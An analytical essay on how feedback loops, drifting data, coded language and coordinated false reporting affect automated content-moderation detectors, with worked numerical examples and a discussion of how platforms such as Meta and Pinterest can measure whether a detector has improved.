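Here ε limits how far the distribution of posts can move for each unit of change in the detector's parameters. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the training loss, so a high γ means the loss has a sharply defined lowest point. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the posts change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ ÷ γ. If this factor is 0.5, a detector that starts 8 units away will be at most 4 away after one round and 2 after the next. If it is 1 or more, retraining may still settle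 down, but it isn't guaranteed to.

In the phrase example, raising the prediction from just under 50% to 50% changes every post, so no finite ε describes the reaction. A platform could soften the reaction by demoting posts gradually as the predicted risk rises.

The theorem assumes that a given detector always produces the same distribution of posts, so it doesn't cover shifts caused by outside events such as pandemics and elections. It also requires the loss to have a single lowest point, which is generally not true of large neural networks when the loss is measured over their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework by letting the data depend on a network's predictions rather than its parameters. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on simulated loan applicants. A platform would have to measure its own users' reactions to know whether the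 condition holds.

### Why a stable detector need not be the best

A stable model is the best model for the data it produces, but another model might do even better on the data that model produces. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to discussion threads.

Suppose a platform predicts how likely each thread is to turn abusive and shows a more prominent warning when the prediction is higher. The warning attracts people looking for a fight. Half the threads are about heated topics and half are about calm ones. If the platform predicts 50% for both, 70% of heated threads and 30% of calm ones turn abusive. Each 10-point change in a prediction moves the abuse rate 2 points in the same direction.

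After the first retraining, the detector predicts 70% for heated threads, which raises the actual rate to 74%. The next prediction is 74%, and the rate becomes 74.8%. Both converge to 75%, where the prediction is correct and retraining no longer changes it. For calm threads, they converge to 25%.

However, predicting 83.3% for heated threads and 16.7% for calm ones gives the lowest average squared error. The actual rates are then 76.7% and 23.3%, so both predictions are too extreme. The error still falls slightly, from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because outcomes are easier to predict when their rates are closer to 0% or 100%. The two solutions are close together if users react weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the distance between them is at most proportional to ε.

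"Best" here means only that the predictor has the lowest prediction error. In this example, the best predictor makes heated threads more abusive than the stable predictor does, and a platform that wanted less abuse would remove the warning. Choosing that action would require a reward for reducing harm, which Meta's PRO attempts to provide.

### Errors that confirm themselves

A detector can also distort its training data without affecting users' behavior, if the platform stores removals that nobody contests as correct.

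Suppose 1,000 posts a week contain a harmless phrase and the detector removes 300 of them. A tenth of the affected authors appeal and win, so the platform restores 30 posts and stores the other 270 as violations. If it stores the 30 restored posts and the 700 it never removed as harmless, 27% of its examples of the phrase are labeled violations. A detector that is retrained weekly and reproduces this rate will remove 270 posts the next week and 243 the week after. At that pace, halving the number of wrongful removals takes seven rounds of retraining.

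If the platform stores only the posts it acted on, 90% of the examples are labeled as violations. A detector that removes anything it rates more likely than not to break the rules will then remove all 1,000 posts. If a tenth of the authors appeal again, the platform will record 90% precision for a phrase that never breaks a rule.

No published study seems to have measured this loop on a moderation platform. The closest evidence is a simulation of recommender systems in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021). In the simulation, a user's interest in an item grows when the system shows it and the user responds well, which leads the system to show it again. Adding random noise to users' interests didn't stop the loop, but occasionally resetting those interests limited it. By the paper's formula, making full resets ten times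 rarer lets interest grow about ten times as large.

The moderation equivalent of a reset would be a fresh verdict from a moderator who doesn't know the detector's decision. The comparison is loose, because the simulated users' interests change, while a wrongly removed post stays harmless. A platform can leave a removal unlabeled until a moderator has checked it. This leaves fewer training examples, and fewer still if the platform cuts back on human review.

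### Forgetting rare harms

Even correct labels can make a detector worse if they cover only recent cases. In the extreme form, called catastrophic forgetting, training on new material destroys skills the model learned earlier. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a warning that moderation models risk this when they adapt to changed rules and new threats, but it doesn't report a measured drop in performance.

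In a neural network, the same parameters help detect many kinds of violation. Suppose engineers update a detector with 10,000 recent prompts after a wave of football abuse. At the rate OpenAI found in its traffic, about four of these would involve self-harm. If a change helps the detector catch hundreds of racist insults but makes it miss self-harm, the four misses will hardly raise the training loss. A type of abuse that appears only around elections might be missing from the update.

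Overall figures can hide the loss. If a rare harm makes up 0.5% of violations and the detector's recall for it falls from 90% to 30%, total recall falls by only 0.3 percentage points. *DriftGuard* (2026) similarly points out that the overall distribution of text may barely change while a detector becomes more likely to miss harmful posts, so its system also tracks signs of toxicity and of missed violations. When these signs trigger an update, the system trains the detector on a selected mix of difficult cases. This caught more toxic content than leaving the detector unchanged or updating it on a random balanced sample.

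### A one-week surge at two discount rates

Suppose 10% of posts containing some phrase normally break the rules, but 60% do during one week of a political crisis. The platform estimates this rate with a weighted average of moderators' verdicts, giving older ones less weight, as Meta's bandit does. It gets the same number of verdicts every day. One version of the estimate multiplies the weight of old verdicts by 0.7 each day, and the other multiplies it by 0.97.

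| Time | True rate | Estimate, discount 0.7 | Estimate, discount 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Second day of the surge | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| Seventh day of the surge | 60% | 56% | 20% |
| Three days after it | 10% | 26% | 19% |
| Seven days after it | 10% | 14% | 18% |

If the platform prioritizes posts for review once the estimate passes 30%, the fast version reacts on the second day and returns to normal three days after the surge, while the slow version never reacts. A week after the surge, the slow version's estimate is also less accurate than the fast version's because it still includes data from most of the crisis.

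The slow version's advantage is that it is more stable in ordinary weeks. Its estimate is about as reliable as an average over 66 days, while the fast version's is about as reliable as an average over fewer than six. With 20 verdicts a day, the typical random error is 0.8 percentage points for the slow version and 2.8 for the fast one. For a rare harm with one verdict a day, the fast version's estimate is only as reliable as an average of about six verdicts.

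A platform can use different rates for different decisions. I would use the fast estimate to decide what moderators see first, since a mistake there wastes a few reviews, and the slow one to decide what the system removes automatically. Neither is suitable after a rule change, because gradual discounting would leave labels that are now wrong in the average for weeks.

### Relabeling and replay

After a rule change, the safest remedy is to relabel the stored posts that the new rule affects. If a platform has 50,000 training examples and the rule affects 4% of them, moderators must relabel 2,000 posts. At 300 expert labels a week, that takes nearly seven weeks, and in the meantime the detector either enforces the old rule or trains without those examples.

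Putting the content rules in a language model's prompt, as Xiaohongshu does, avoids most of this delay. But *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes in wording or presentation can alter decisions about posts that the rule change wasn't meant to affect. It proposes a system that compares each new post with stored cases and decides by a vote among the current labels of those that are sufficiently similar. Relabeling a case then changes later decisions without retraining, though moderators still have to find the cases that need new labels.

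Replay, which mixes old cases into each update, is the most direct protection against forgetting. There is some support for it in the Persian tweets, where LLaMA-3 averaged an F1 of 79.0 when trained on all ten years together and 63.5 when trained separately on each year. But the combined training set was also about ten times as large, so the comparison doesn't show how much the variety of years helped. Justen and colleagues warn that outdated examples can hurt performance on new comments and suggest discarding them gradually. A platform can follow both recommendations by keeping examples of rare harms, relabeling them when rules change, and discarding ordinary old posts.

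Moderators' drift needs a different check. A platform can slip posts they judged months ago back into the queue and compare the verdicts. A system by Mou and colleagues tracks an expert's recent accuracy and sends her fewer cases when that accuracy drops. Their hate-speech test used simulated experts. The system also requires checking whether the expert was right, which in moderation usually means asking another moderator.

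### Test sets, small steps and rollback

A fixed test set can reveal forgetting by showing that a detector now misses a threat it used to catch, but it reveals little about how the detector handles new content. Di Bonaventura and colleagues found no clear relationship between their models' rankings on four standard hate-speech benchmarks and their rankings on posts from successive years. A platform therefore needs to test on both old and recent cases, and to relabel the old ones whenever the rules change.

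Engineers can also limit how far each update moves the detector, for example by penalizing differences from a reference copy, as KuaiMod's training does. This reduces the damage from one bad batch of labels but slows the correction of real mistakes. Small changes may also add up over time. If a platform replaces the reference copy before every daily update, a detector that moves one unit a day in the same direction can be 30 units from where it started after a month. Keeping the same reference copy for longer prevents this, but it also holds the detector closer to what it learned from older content.

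*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) argues against retraining every time a monitor reports drift, because the apparent drift may come from corrupted data that the model would then learn from. Its proposed system retrains only if three conditions hold and otherwise alerts an engineer. Each retrained model must pass a two-stage trial before full deployment, and if it fails, the system goes back to the previous version.

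Such trials catch common failures more easily than rare ones. At OpenAI's rate for self-harm, a trial on 10,000 posts would include only about four cases, too few to tell 90% recall from 60%. Engineers can add stored examples of rare harms to the trial. If bad labels caused a failure, engineers also have to remove them from the training data. Restoring yesterday's detector leaves those labels in place, and the next update would repeat the mistake.

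## How do outsiders manipulate the feedback?

Some bad labels are deliberate. People who lose posts or income to a detector have a reason to interfere with it, and others want to use it to silence somebody they dislike. They can evade it by changing their content so that the detector no longer recognizes it, or manipulate its feedback by distorting the signals it learns from. Retraining on recent labels helps a detector catch up with evasion, but makes it worse if outsiders have distorted those labels.

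### When the platform moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo et al., 2015) models evasion as a game. In moderation terms, the platform publishes its detector, and each user then decides whether to alter a post before submitting it. Acceptance is worth +1 to the user and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. A user who expects a rejection will therefore alter the post if the easiest acceptable version takes effort worth less than 2. The platform wants its verdicts to be right about the original posts.

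Suppose every honest account has a reputation score above 10, every spammer has 10 or less, each extra point costs a user 1, and being accepted is worth 2. If the platform accepts any account above 10, spammers with scores between 8 and 10 will buy the points they need. If it requires 12 instead, no spammer gains by buying enough points, but every honest account still does. The platform then makes no mistakes, but honest accounts between 10 and 12 have to pay for points they didn't need before. The model measures only the platform's accuracy, so it ignores this cost to honest users.

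If a point costs only 0.1, spammers can gain almost 20 points, and the platform would have to require 30 to keep them out. If the scale stops at 25, a spammer who starts above 5 can meet any requirement that an honest account can. The model therefore predicts that a feature can lose most of its value when evasion costs little, however well it identified spam before people knew it mattered.

Hardt and colleagues tried this approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers would lose income by removing links and phone numbers but could easily change the number of words. Their classifier beat a standard one even with only a small amount of gaming and with errors in the assumed costs. The experiment supports relying on features that are costly to change, but they chose the costs roughly and simulated the spammers' reactions,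 so it doesn't measure how real spammers respond.

Strategic classification is a case of performative prediction in which the platform plans for users' reactions instead of retraining its classifier after they react. The platform may be unable to plan perfectly in practice. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient method can find even a locally best classifier in general.

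Platforms usually keep their detectors secret, which makes evasion harder. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defenses against abuse, recommends giving people who probe a system as little feedback as possible, and giving it late. This also hurts honest users, who can't correct a post or argue an appeal well if they don't know what went wrong. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy lasts, since some details leak and outsiders can infer more of them from the system's decisions.

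### Coded language

*Stronger Together* (2025) describes "algospeak", wording that people use to evade automated text moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide". People may also use it to discuss sensitive topics, so somebody mourning a friend may choose the same word as somebody encouraging self-harm.

Dog whistles are expressions that have an ordinary meaning for most readers and a second, often hateful, meaning for a small group. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled more than 300 of them in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* and found that toxicity detection misses harmful content containing them. GPT-3, the language model they tested, recognized some kinds much better than others. Newer models may do better, but new dog whistles can appear after any model's training ends.

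People who disguise their posts in code lose the readers who can't understand it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) used seven language models to examine COVID-19 misinformation at five levels of disguise. More disguise made the text harder to detect but also harder to understand. The readers were language models too, so the results don't show at what point people would lose the meaning. A spammer who has to reach strangers would probably lose many readers by using code, while a closed community that shares the code would lose almost none.

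When a platform bans a coded term, users tend to replace it with another. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes this cycle and notes that it extends to images and sounds, some of which were innocuous until a cultural event gave them a new meaning. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) points out that detectors struggle with many dog whistles because they are also everyday words.

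A crackdown on a coded word can mostly harm honest users. Suppose 10,000 posts a week contain the word and 200 use it in the coded sense. A ban would remove 9,800 innocent posts. A detector that uses context might catch 80% of the coded uses and wrongly flag 5% of the ordinary ones, which means 160 correct flags and 490 wrong ones. If half of the honest users then avoid the word, the coded share of its uses rises from 2% to about 4%, so the word looks more suspicious even though nobody is posting more abuse.

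### Spam reported as legitimate

Gmail users can report a filtering mistake by marking a message as "not spam". Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly mark their own spam this way in bulk, to shift the boundary the filter has learned between spam and legitimate mail. He counts at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't give the number of false reports or say whether any attempt changed what Gmail let through, so his account is good evidence that spammers try this but not that it works.

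A few dozen accounts can be enough to get spam past a filter trained on user labels. Suppose honest users mark 1,000 messages of one type as spam, and 40 accounts controlled by a spammer each mark 30 as legitimate. Only 45% of the labels are then "spam", so a filter that gives these messages a 45% spam score and blocks anything above 50% will let them through. If the platform counts at most five labels per account, the spammer contributes only 200, and the share of "spam" labels rises to 83%. To get it below 50%, the spammer would need more than 200 accounts, compared with 34 without the cap.

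That is a real improvement, but people can buy accounts. Bursztein attributes much of the black market in accounts to per-account limits. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan that somebody had mass-produced, probably to use or sell once they had aged. Meta discusses them as a fraud problem and doesn't connect them to false reporting, but someone with a stock of accounts like that could get around both caps and rules that trust older accounts more.

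Outsiders manipulate other kinds of feedback too. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push down its ranking in the app stores. Bursztein has also seen attackers add fake engagement to innocent people's content, either to cover their tracks or to get Google to penalize the owner.

### Coordinated false reports

Meta uses the term "mass reporting" for coordinated abuse of its reporting systems to get accounts or content wrongly taken down. In July 2021, it removed E47, a Vietnamese Facebook group that had mobilized members to report posts they disliked (Pearson, *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*). That December, the company announced it had removed a separate network in Vietnam. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) says the network's members filed hundreds and in some cases thousands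 of complaints against activists and other critics of the government. They relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, so a search for fake profiles would have missed many of these accounts.

*Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of about 2,800 accounts, Groups and Pages in Indonesia that falsely accused people, mostly in the Wahhabi Muslim community, of violations ranging from bullying to terrorism. Its members replaced letters with numbers to disguise their posts about targets, using evasion to protect a campaign of manipulation. Some also created accounts that impersonated real people, then reported the real people as impostors.

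In Bolivia, a network that Meta linked to the government and its party combined false reports with fake accounts to try to silence the opposition (Nimmo and Gleicher (2023), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022*). In announcing these cases, Meta didn't say how many reports succeeded or whether any changed a detector. The company's 2026 report covers five kinds of threat but not mass reporting.

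### Does a false report change the detector?

People often assume that mass reporting retrains the detector. Whether it does depends on how the platform uses a report.

| Platform's response to a false report | Immediate harm | Effect on later training |
|---|---|---|
| A moderator reviews the post and clears it | Wasted review time | A correct "harmless" label |
| A moderator reviews the post and wrongly removes it | Wrongful removal | A false "violation" label |
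| The system hides the post once it has enough reports | Wrongful removal | False only if the platform stores the removal as a violation |
| The system uses the report itself as a label | None until the next update | A false "violation" label |

Kuaishou's moderators set the labels, so false reports can distort KuaiMod's training only by affecting which videos it includes or through the moderators' labeling mistakes. The Gmail campaigns targeted the labels directly.

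A reporting campaign can do harm without changing any detector. Suppose an activist has 100 harmless posts, and moderators wrongly remove 2% of the harmless posts they review. If they would normally review one of her posts, the expected number of wrongful removals is 0.02. If a network reports all 100, the expected number is two. If new reports keep reopening cases until each post has had five independent reviews, and one adverse verdict is enough to remove a post, the number rises to almost ten. The moderators are as accurate as before, but they review her posts far more often than other users' posts.

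### Weighting reporters by past accuracy

Ignoring reports would be a mistake, because most people probably file them honestly. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that Yahoo Answers users who filed more reports also had more of them upheld, and concluded that people generally weren't exploiting the system. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, since it would be perfect even if exactly half of each user's reports were false. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) notes that reports can also come from political opponents or people with a grudge.

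A platform can instead weight each report by the share of the reporter's past reports that moderators upheld. Imagine two posts waiting for review. Thirty coordinated accounts with an accuracy of 0.1 have reported a harmless post, and three reliable users with an accuracy of 0.9 have reported a real threat. The totals are

30 × 0.1 = 3.0 for the harmless post

3 × 0.9 = 2.7 for the threat.

Weighting nearly eliminates the group's ten-to-one advantage, but the harmless post still goes first. Squaring the weights would reverse the order, with totals of 0.3 for the harmless post and 2.43 for the other, though the group could put the harmless post first again with 244 accounts.

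New accounts are a harder problem because they have no record. If each starts at 0.5, six new accounts match the 30 discredited ones. If each starts at 0.1, only a group of 28 or more honest newcomers can outweigh three established users. Manipulators can also earn a good record by reporting obvious spam. An account with 90 of 100 reports upheld can file ten false ones and still have an accuracy of 82%.

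The score also reflects the moderators' bias. If moderators often miss threats in a minority language, users who correctly report those threats will look unreliable, and the platform will give their reports less attention.

### When raters set the standard

Community Notes on X also uses raters' records, but it checks them against an outcome that the ratings themselves produce. Its code drops a rater unless at least two-thirds of their ratings match the notes' final status. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran that code on simulated ratings. The filter removed most hostile raters when there were few of them. But when about 12% of raters consistently voted against helpful notes, they shifted the outcome so much that the filter no longer identified them, and no helpful notes got through.

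A coordinated group that voted only against one side's helpful notes had to make up about 20% of raters to block all of them. When the other raters had polarized views and chose notes according to viewpoint, as few as 5% of raters could block nine in ten.

These percentages may make an attack look easier than it is, because the real dataset had about 1.15 million raters and 5% would be nearly 58,000 accounts. But the simulated notes had an average of 92 ratings, so 20% is only about 18 hostile ratings per note. A small group might supply that many on a few chosen notes, though the filter could catch its members because they wouldn't control the outcomes of other notes. Truong and colleagues assigned hostile raters at random and didn't test this kind of targeted attack.

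Rewarding agreement can also change the ratings of honest contributors. In September 2022, X began linking contributors' right to write notes to their agreement with past outcomes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang et al., 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity, but people could also have begun to judge notes more on their merits, which is what X would want. Elon Musk's takeover of the company in October 2022 further complicates the comparison.

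One proposal is to give more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable once the model has accounted for their viewpoint and generosity. This method predicted unseen ratings better than X's algorithm and doesn't penalize consistent disagreement. But predictable raters aren't necessarily honest, and a disciplined group of manipulators might be very predictable.

### What the defenses cost

Requiring a moderator's verdict before a report becomes a training label blocks the most direct form of poisoning, but it also leaves most reports out of training. If users report 10,000 posts a day and moderators can check 500, the other 9,500 are not used. Attackers can make this worse by adding 10,000 false reports. If moderators choose at random, they will then check only about 250 of the honest ones.

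Caps also discard honest work. Bursztein suggests instead giving less weight to each additional example from the same user. Suppose a user's first report counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on. A volunteer who correctly reports 200 spam posts gets a total weight of about 5.9. If 40 accounts file five reports each, their 200 reports get a total weight of about 91. The rule stops one account from dominating, but it favors a group with many accounts over a dedicated volunteer.

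Detecting coordination requires care because honest people also report the same content at the same time. Members of a threatened community may ask one another to report the threat, and a viral post can draw thousands of independent complaints within an hour. Nimmo and colleagues report that Meta investigated networks by hand before automating detection, partly to avoid silencing innocent users. Investigating by hand first lowers that risk but gives a new network more time to operate.

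Delaying updates gives engineers time to notice an attack. Bursztein recommends running a new classifier on live traffic without letting it act, then comparing its decisions with the old one's. If the new classifier would accept a large group of messages that the old one blocked, engineers can check who supplied the labels. But the delay also postpones honest corrections. On Yahoo Answers, users reported half of the bad posts within ten minutes, and a platform that waited a day to use those reports would lose most of that speed.

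Platforms can avoid part of this trade-off by letting a report move a post up the review queue immediately, but waiting for a verdict before removing the post or using the report for training. To protect the targets of repeated false reports, platforms should let a moderator's decision to clear a post stand unless somebody raises a new reason. Moderators should also check a random sample of reports from low-weight accounts, since otherwise the platform can't discover which honest people it is ignoring. Those people may stop reporting. In *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), some users had concluded from bad experiences that reporting rarely gets anything removed.

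Screening user reports does not protect a system that learns from behavior, such as Meta's PRO, which counts each account separately. A scraper could exploit this by abandoning every account that received a warning. PRO would then learn to send more warnings because scraping stopped on the warned accounts, even though it continued on others. There is no published case of anyone doing this on purpose. To detect it, Meta would have to identify all the accounts that one person controls and measure the outcome across them.

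## How can an operator tell whether the detector has improved?

Most of the numbers a feedback loop produces come from posts the detector flagged, so they can improve while the detector gets worse. Suppose a detector flags 10,000 posts and moderators find that 8,000 break the rules, a precision of 80%. Engineers then raise the threshold so that it flags 5,000 posts, of which 4,500 are violations. Precision rises to 90%, wrong flags fall from 2,000 to 500, and appeals will probably fall too. But the detector now catches 3,500 fewer violations, and the operator won't find out unless somebody checks unflagged posts.

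### Estimating missed violations

Suppose a million posts go unflagged at the original threshold. Moderators review a random sample of 1,000 and find 5 violations, or 0.5%, which implies about 5,000 missed violations among the million. The detector catches 8,000 of roughly 13,000 violations, so its recall is about 62%. At the higher threshold, it catches 4,500 of the same 13,000, and recall drops to about 35%.

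Five violations are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, or between 1,600 and 11,600 missed violations, which puts recall anywhere from 41% to 83%. That range is too wide to tell whether an ordinary update helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 5,000 missed violations to 4,000, the operator would have to review about 70,000 unflagged posts before the update and another 70,000 after it.

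### Weighting each post by its chance of review

The operator can get a better estimate from the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily where violations are likely. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend dividing posts into groups by a classifier's score and sampling each group at its own rate. Each violation the moderators find then counts as more than one, depending on how likely the post was to be reviewed:

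estimated missed violations = Σ (1 ÷ p),

where the sum runs over the violations in the sample and p is each post's probability of review. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. The correction for uneven reviews of two communities was a simple case of it.

Suppose 20,000 of the million unflagged posts have middling scores and contain 4,000 of the missed violations, while the other 980,000 have low scores and contain 1,000. Moderators review 200 posts from the smaller group and 800 from the larger one. Each violation they find in the smaller group counts as 100, because they reviewed one post in 100 there, and each one in the larger group counts as 1,225. If they find 40 violations in the smaller group and 1 in the larger, the estimate is 4,000 + 1,225 = 5,225. The typical error is about 1,200 posts, compared with 2,200 for a simple random sample of 1,000 posts. A simple random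 sample would need about 3,200 reviews to be as accurate.

Skipping the low-scoring group, where only one of 800 reviewed posts was a violation, would make the operator undercount violations. If all 1,000 reviews went to the middling scores, the estimate would be about 4,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 3,500 to 4,500. That interval is much narrower, but it excludes the true number, 5,000. Posts with no chance of review have p = 0, and no weight can make up for them because they never appear in the sample. The omission isn't visible in the formula's result. The same problem occurs if a platform has no moderators for a language, can't read encrypted messages, or deletes posts before anyone can sample them.

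Pinterest, an image-sharing service, has built its daily measurements around this problem. In Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, the chance of drawing an item is proportional to

views × (risk score + ε).

The small constant ε gives items with scores near zero some chance of selection. Items without a score get a stand-in value, such as the day's median, so new content can still be sampled. If ε is 0.01, an item with a score of 0.9 is about 91 times as likely to be drawn as an equally viewed item with a score of almost zero. If both turn out to be violations, the low-scoring one counts about 91 times as much in the estimate.

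The risk scores come from Pinterest's own enforcement models, but a poor score mostly makes the estimate less precise instead of biasing it, so the method can be used to judge a detector whose scores might be wrong. However, when a few items have very large weights, finding a violation in one of them can double the day's estimate. Pinterest therefore also tracks how many equally weighted items would give the same precision as the sample.

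### When the labels are wrong

Both methods assume that whoever labels the sample gets it right. For rare violations, even a very low rate of false alarms can ruin the estimate. Dobi and colleagues give the relationship as

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate),

where the recall and the false-positive rate are the labeler's. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the labeler catches 90% of violations but wrongly marks 0.1% of innocent content, the measured rate is 0.19%. Prevalence would seem almost twice as high as it is.

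The same problem affects the 5 violations in 1,000 unflagged posts. If moderators miss nothing but wrongly condemn 0.2% of innocent posts, about two of the five are false alarms. The detector then missed about 3,000 violations, and its recall is 73%, not 62%. An operator can correct for this with

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate),

but only if it knows the labeler's error rates well. If experts recheck 1,000 innocent posts and find two wrong labels, the real false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.7%. The top of that range is above the measured rate of 0.5%, so the corrected estimate could be zero. It is much cheaper to have experts recheck the five violations. Pinterest does something similar when prevalence jumps: it labels the same items again and sends the most influential violations to experts before it accepts the increase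 as real.

Pinterest now has a language model label its samples, which is about 15 times faster than human review and costs less than a tenth as much. Before using the model for a new rule, Pinterest compares its labels with the majority verdict of three people. Most operators couldn't afford daily measurement without similar help. But if a language model also decides which posts to remove, the labeler and the detector may misread the same slang, and the measurement would then record the mistake as a correct decision.

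### What each check misses

An operator can check a detector in several ways, and none of them covers every kind of error.

| Check | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Wrongful removals and missed violations among posts the operator can sample | Rare harms, unless the sample is very large |
| Prevalence | How much violating content people see | Wrongful removals, and the cause of a change |
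| Held-out control group | What difference a new detector makes | Effects that spread from one group to the other |
| Fixed expert test set | Whether a new version still handles known cases | New kinds of abuse |
| Reversals on appeal | Some wrongful removals | Uncontested mistakes and most missed violations |

Pairing with a second measure matters more for prevalence than for the others, because a platform could bring prevalence to zero by removing everything. Prevalence is also too imprecise to track the rarest harms. For violations that people seldom see, Meta can publish only an upper limit. If moderators label 10,000 random views and find no violations, the operator can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3 in 10,000. The true share could double from 1 in 100,000 views to 2 in 100,000, and this limit would probably not change.

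Appeal figures are easy to misread. The number of decisions reversed on appeal falls when a detector makes fewer mistakes, but also when the appeal form is harder to find. The people who appeal are also not typical of those who were wrongly punished.

A fixed test set can also make a detector look better than it is. Engineers try many versions and keep the one with the best score, which is partly luck. On a test of 1,000 posts, a version that is right 90% of the time will typically score about one percentage point too high or too low. If engineers compare 20 equally good versions whose errors are independent, the winner's score will typically be almost two points too high. Versions of one detector usually share many errors, which reduces the effect, but it is still sensible to check the winner on a second, hidden test set.

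A control group gives the best evidence of whether the new detector helped. The operator keeps the old detector for, say, 5% of users chosen at random, then labels a random sample of what each group sees. An election or a football final affects both groups, so it can't be mistaken for an effect of the update. Kuaishou's A/B tests had a control group but counted user reports, so they provide little evidence about violations.

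Control groups have problems of their own. If the new detector discourages spammers, they will also post less to the users who still have the old one, and the comparison will understate the benefit. The comparison will overstate the benefit, as in Meta's PRO tests, if spammers shift their work to the users with the old detector. The platform also has to keep the old detector out of the new one's training loop, because retraining it on verdicts that the new one helped select would make the two more alike. And a platform can't leave illegal content up for 5% of its users for the sake of a test.

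To find out only which of two detectors classifies better, the operator can run both on the same posts and have moderators judge the disagreements. Suppose each detector flags 10,000 posts, and 9,000 of these are flagged by both. Moderators review the other 2,000 without knowing which detector flagged them. They find that 700 of the 1,000 posts flagged only by the new detector break the rules, compared with 500 of the 1,000 flagged only by the old one. The new detector therefore catches 200 more violations and wrongly flags 200 fewer posts, whatever the total number of violations. This comparison takes 2,000 reviews instead of 140,000. It can't reveal violations that both detectors miss or how users will react to the new one, but it is a quick way to reject an update that makes things worse.

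### The figures Meta publishes

In December 2025, Meta began publishing its precision, the share of its removals that were correct. It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of June 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

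Meta also describes the 2025 mistakes as less than 0.1% of all content. This figure is far lower than one removal in ten because it divides the same wrongful removals by hundreds of billions of posts, nearly all of which nobody would have considered removing. If 200 billion posts appeared in a quarter, 0.1% of them would be 200 million.

Instagram's rise from 87% to 92% may reflect a real improvement in the detector. But it also came after Meta decided to allow more speech and to aim its automated systems more narrowly, which may have raised precision at the expense of recall. The overview of the 2026 report doesn't give recall, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

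Averages also hide failures that are local or brief. If one language accounted for 2% of removals and half of those were wrong, overall precision would fall only from 92% to about 91%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. If false positives doubled for three days, their total for the quarter would rise by about 3%.

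As in 2024, some of the change in Meta's prevalence figures came from changes in labeling. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributes to better training for the people who label the samples. On Facebook, the same category then fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But Meta had said in March that AI would also help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. If it changed both enforcement and measurement in the same half-year, some of the fall could come from the change in measurement. Meta could settle this by having people label one of the new samples and AI label one of the old ones.

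### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

These problems matter more now that language models are taking over work from moderators. Meta has given them about half of its human review requests and is aiming for over 90% on some types of content. Summaries of the *Financial Times* report of June 2026 give different years for the first figure. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025, while Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* says 2026.

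Meta says it is rolling out language models to improve quality, not to save money. It reports that in tests since March, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and caught 10% more violations. Employees disagree about whether the models are ready. One told the *Financial Times* that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

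The two percentages don't show whether wrongful removals fell, because "mistakes" could mean every wrong decision or only the removal of posts that broke no rules.

| | People | Model, if all errors fall 13% | Model, if wrongful removals fall 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 800 | 880 | 880 |
| Violations missed | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Innocent posts removed | 200 | 228 | 174 |

On the broader reading, the model makes 348 errors instead of 400, and both of Meta's claims are true, but it also removes 14% more posts that break no rules than people did. The starting figures are invented, and different ones could give the opposite result. No one can know which is right unless Meta publishes the two kinds of error separately.

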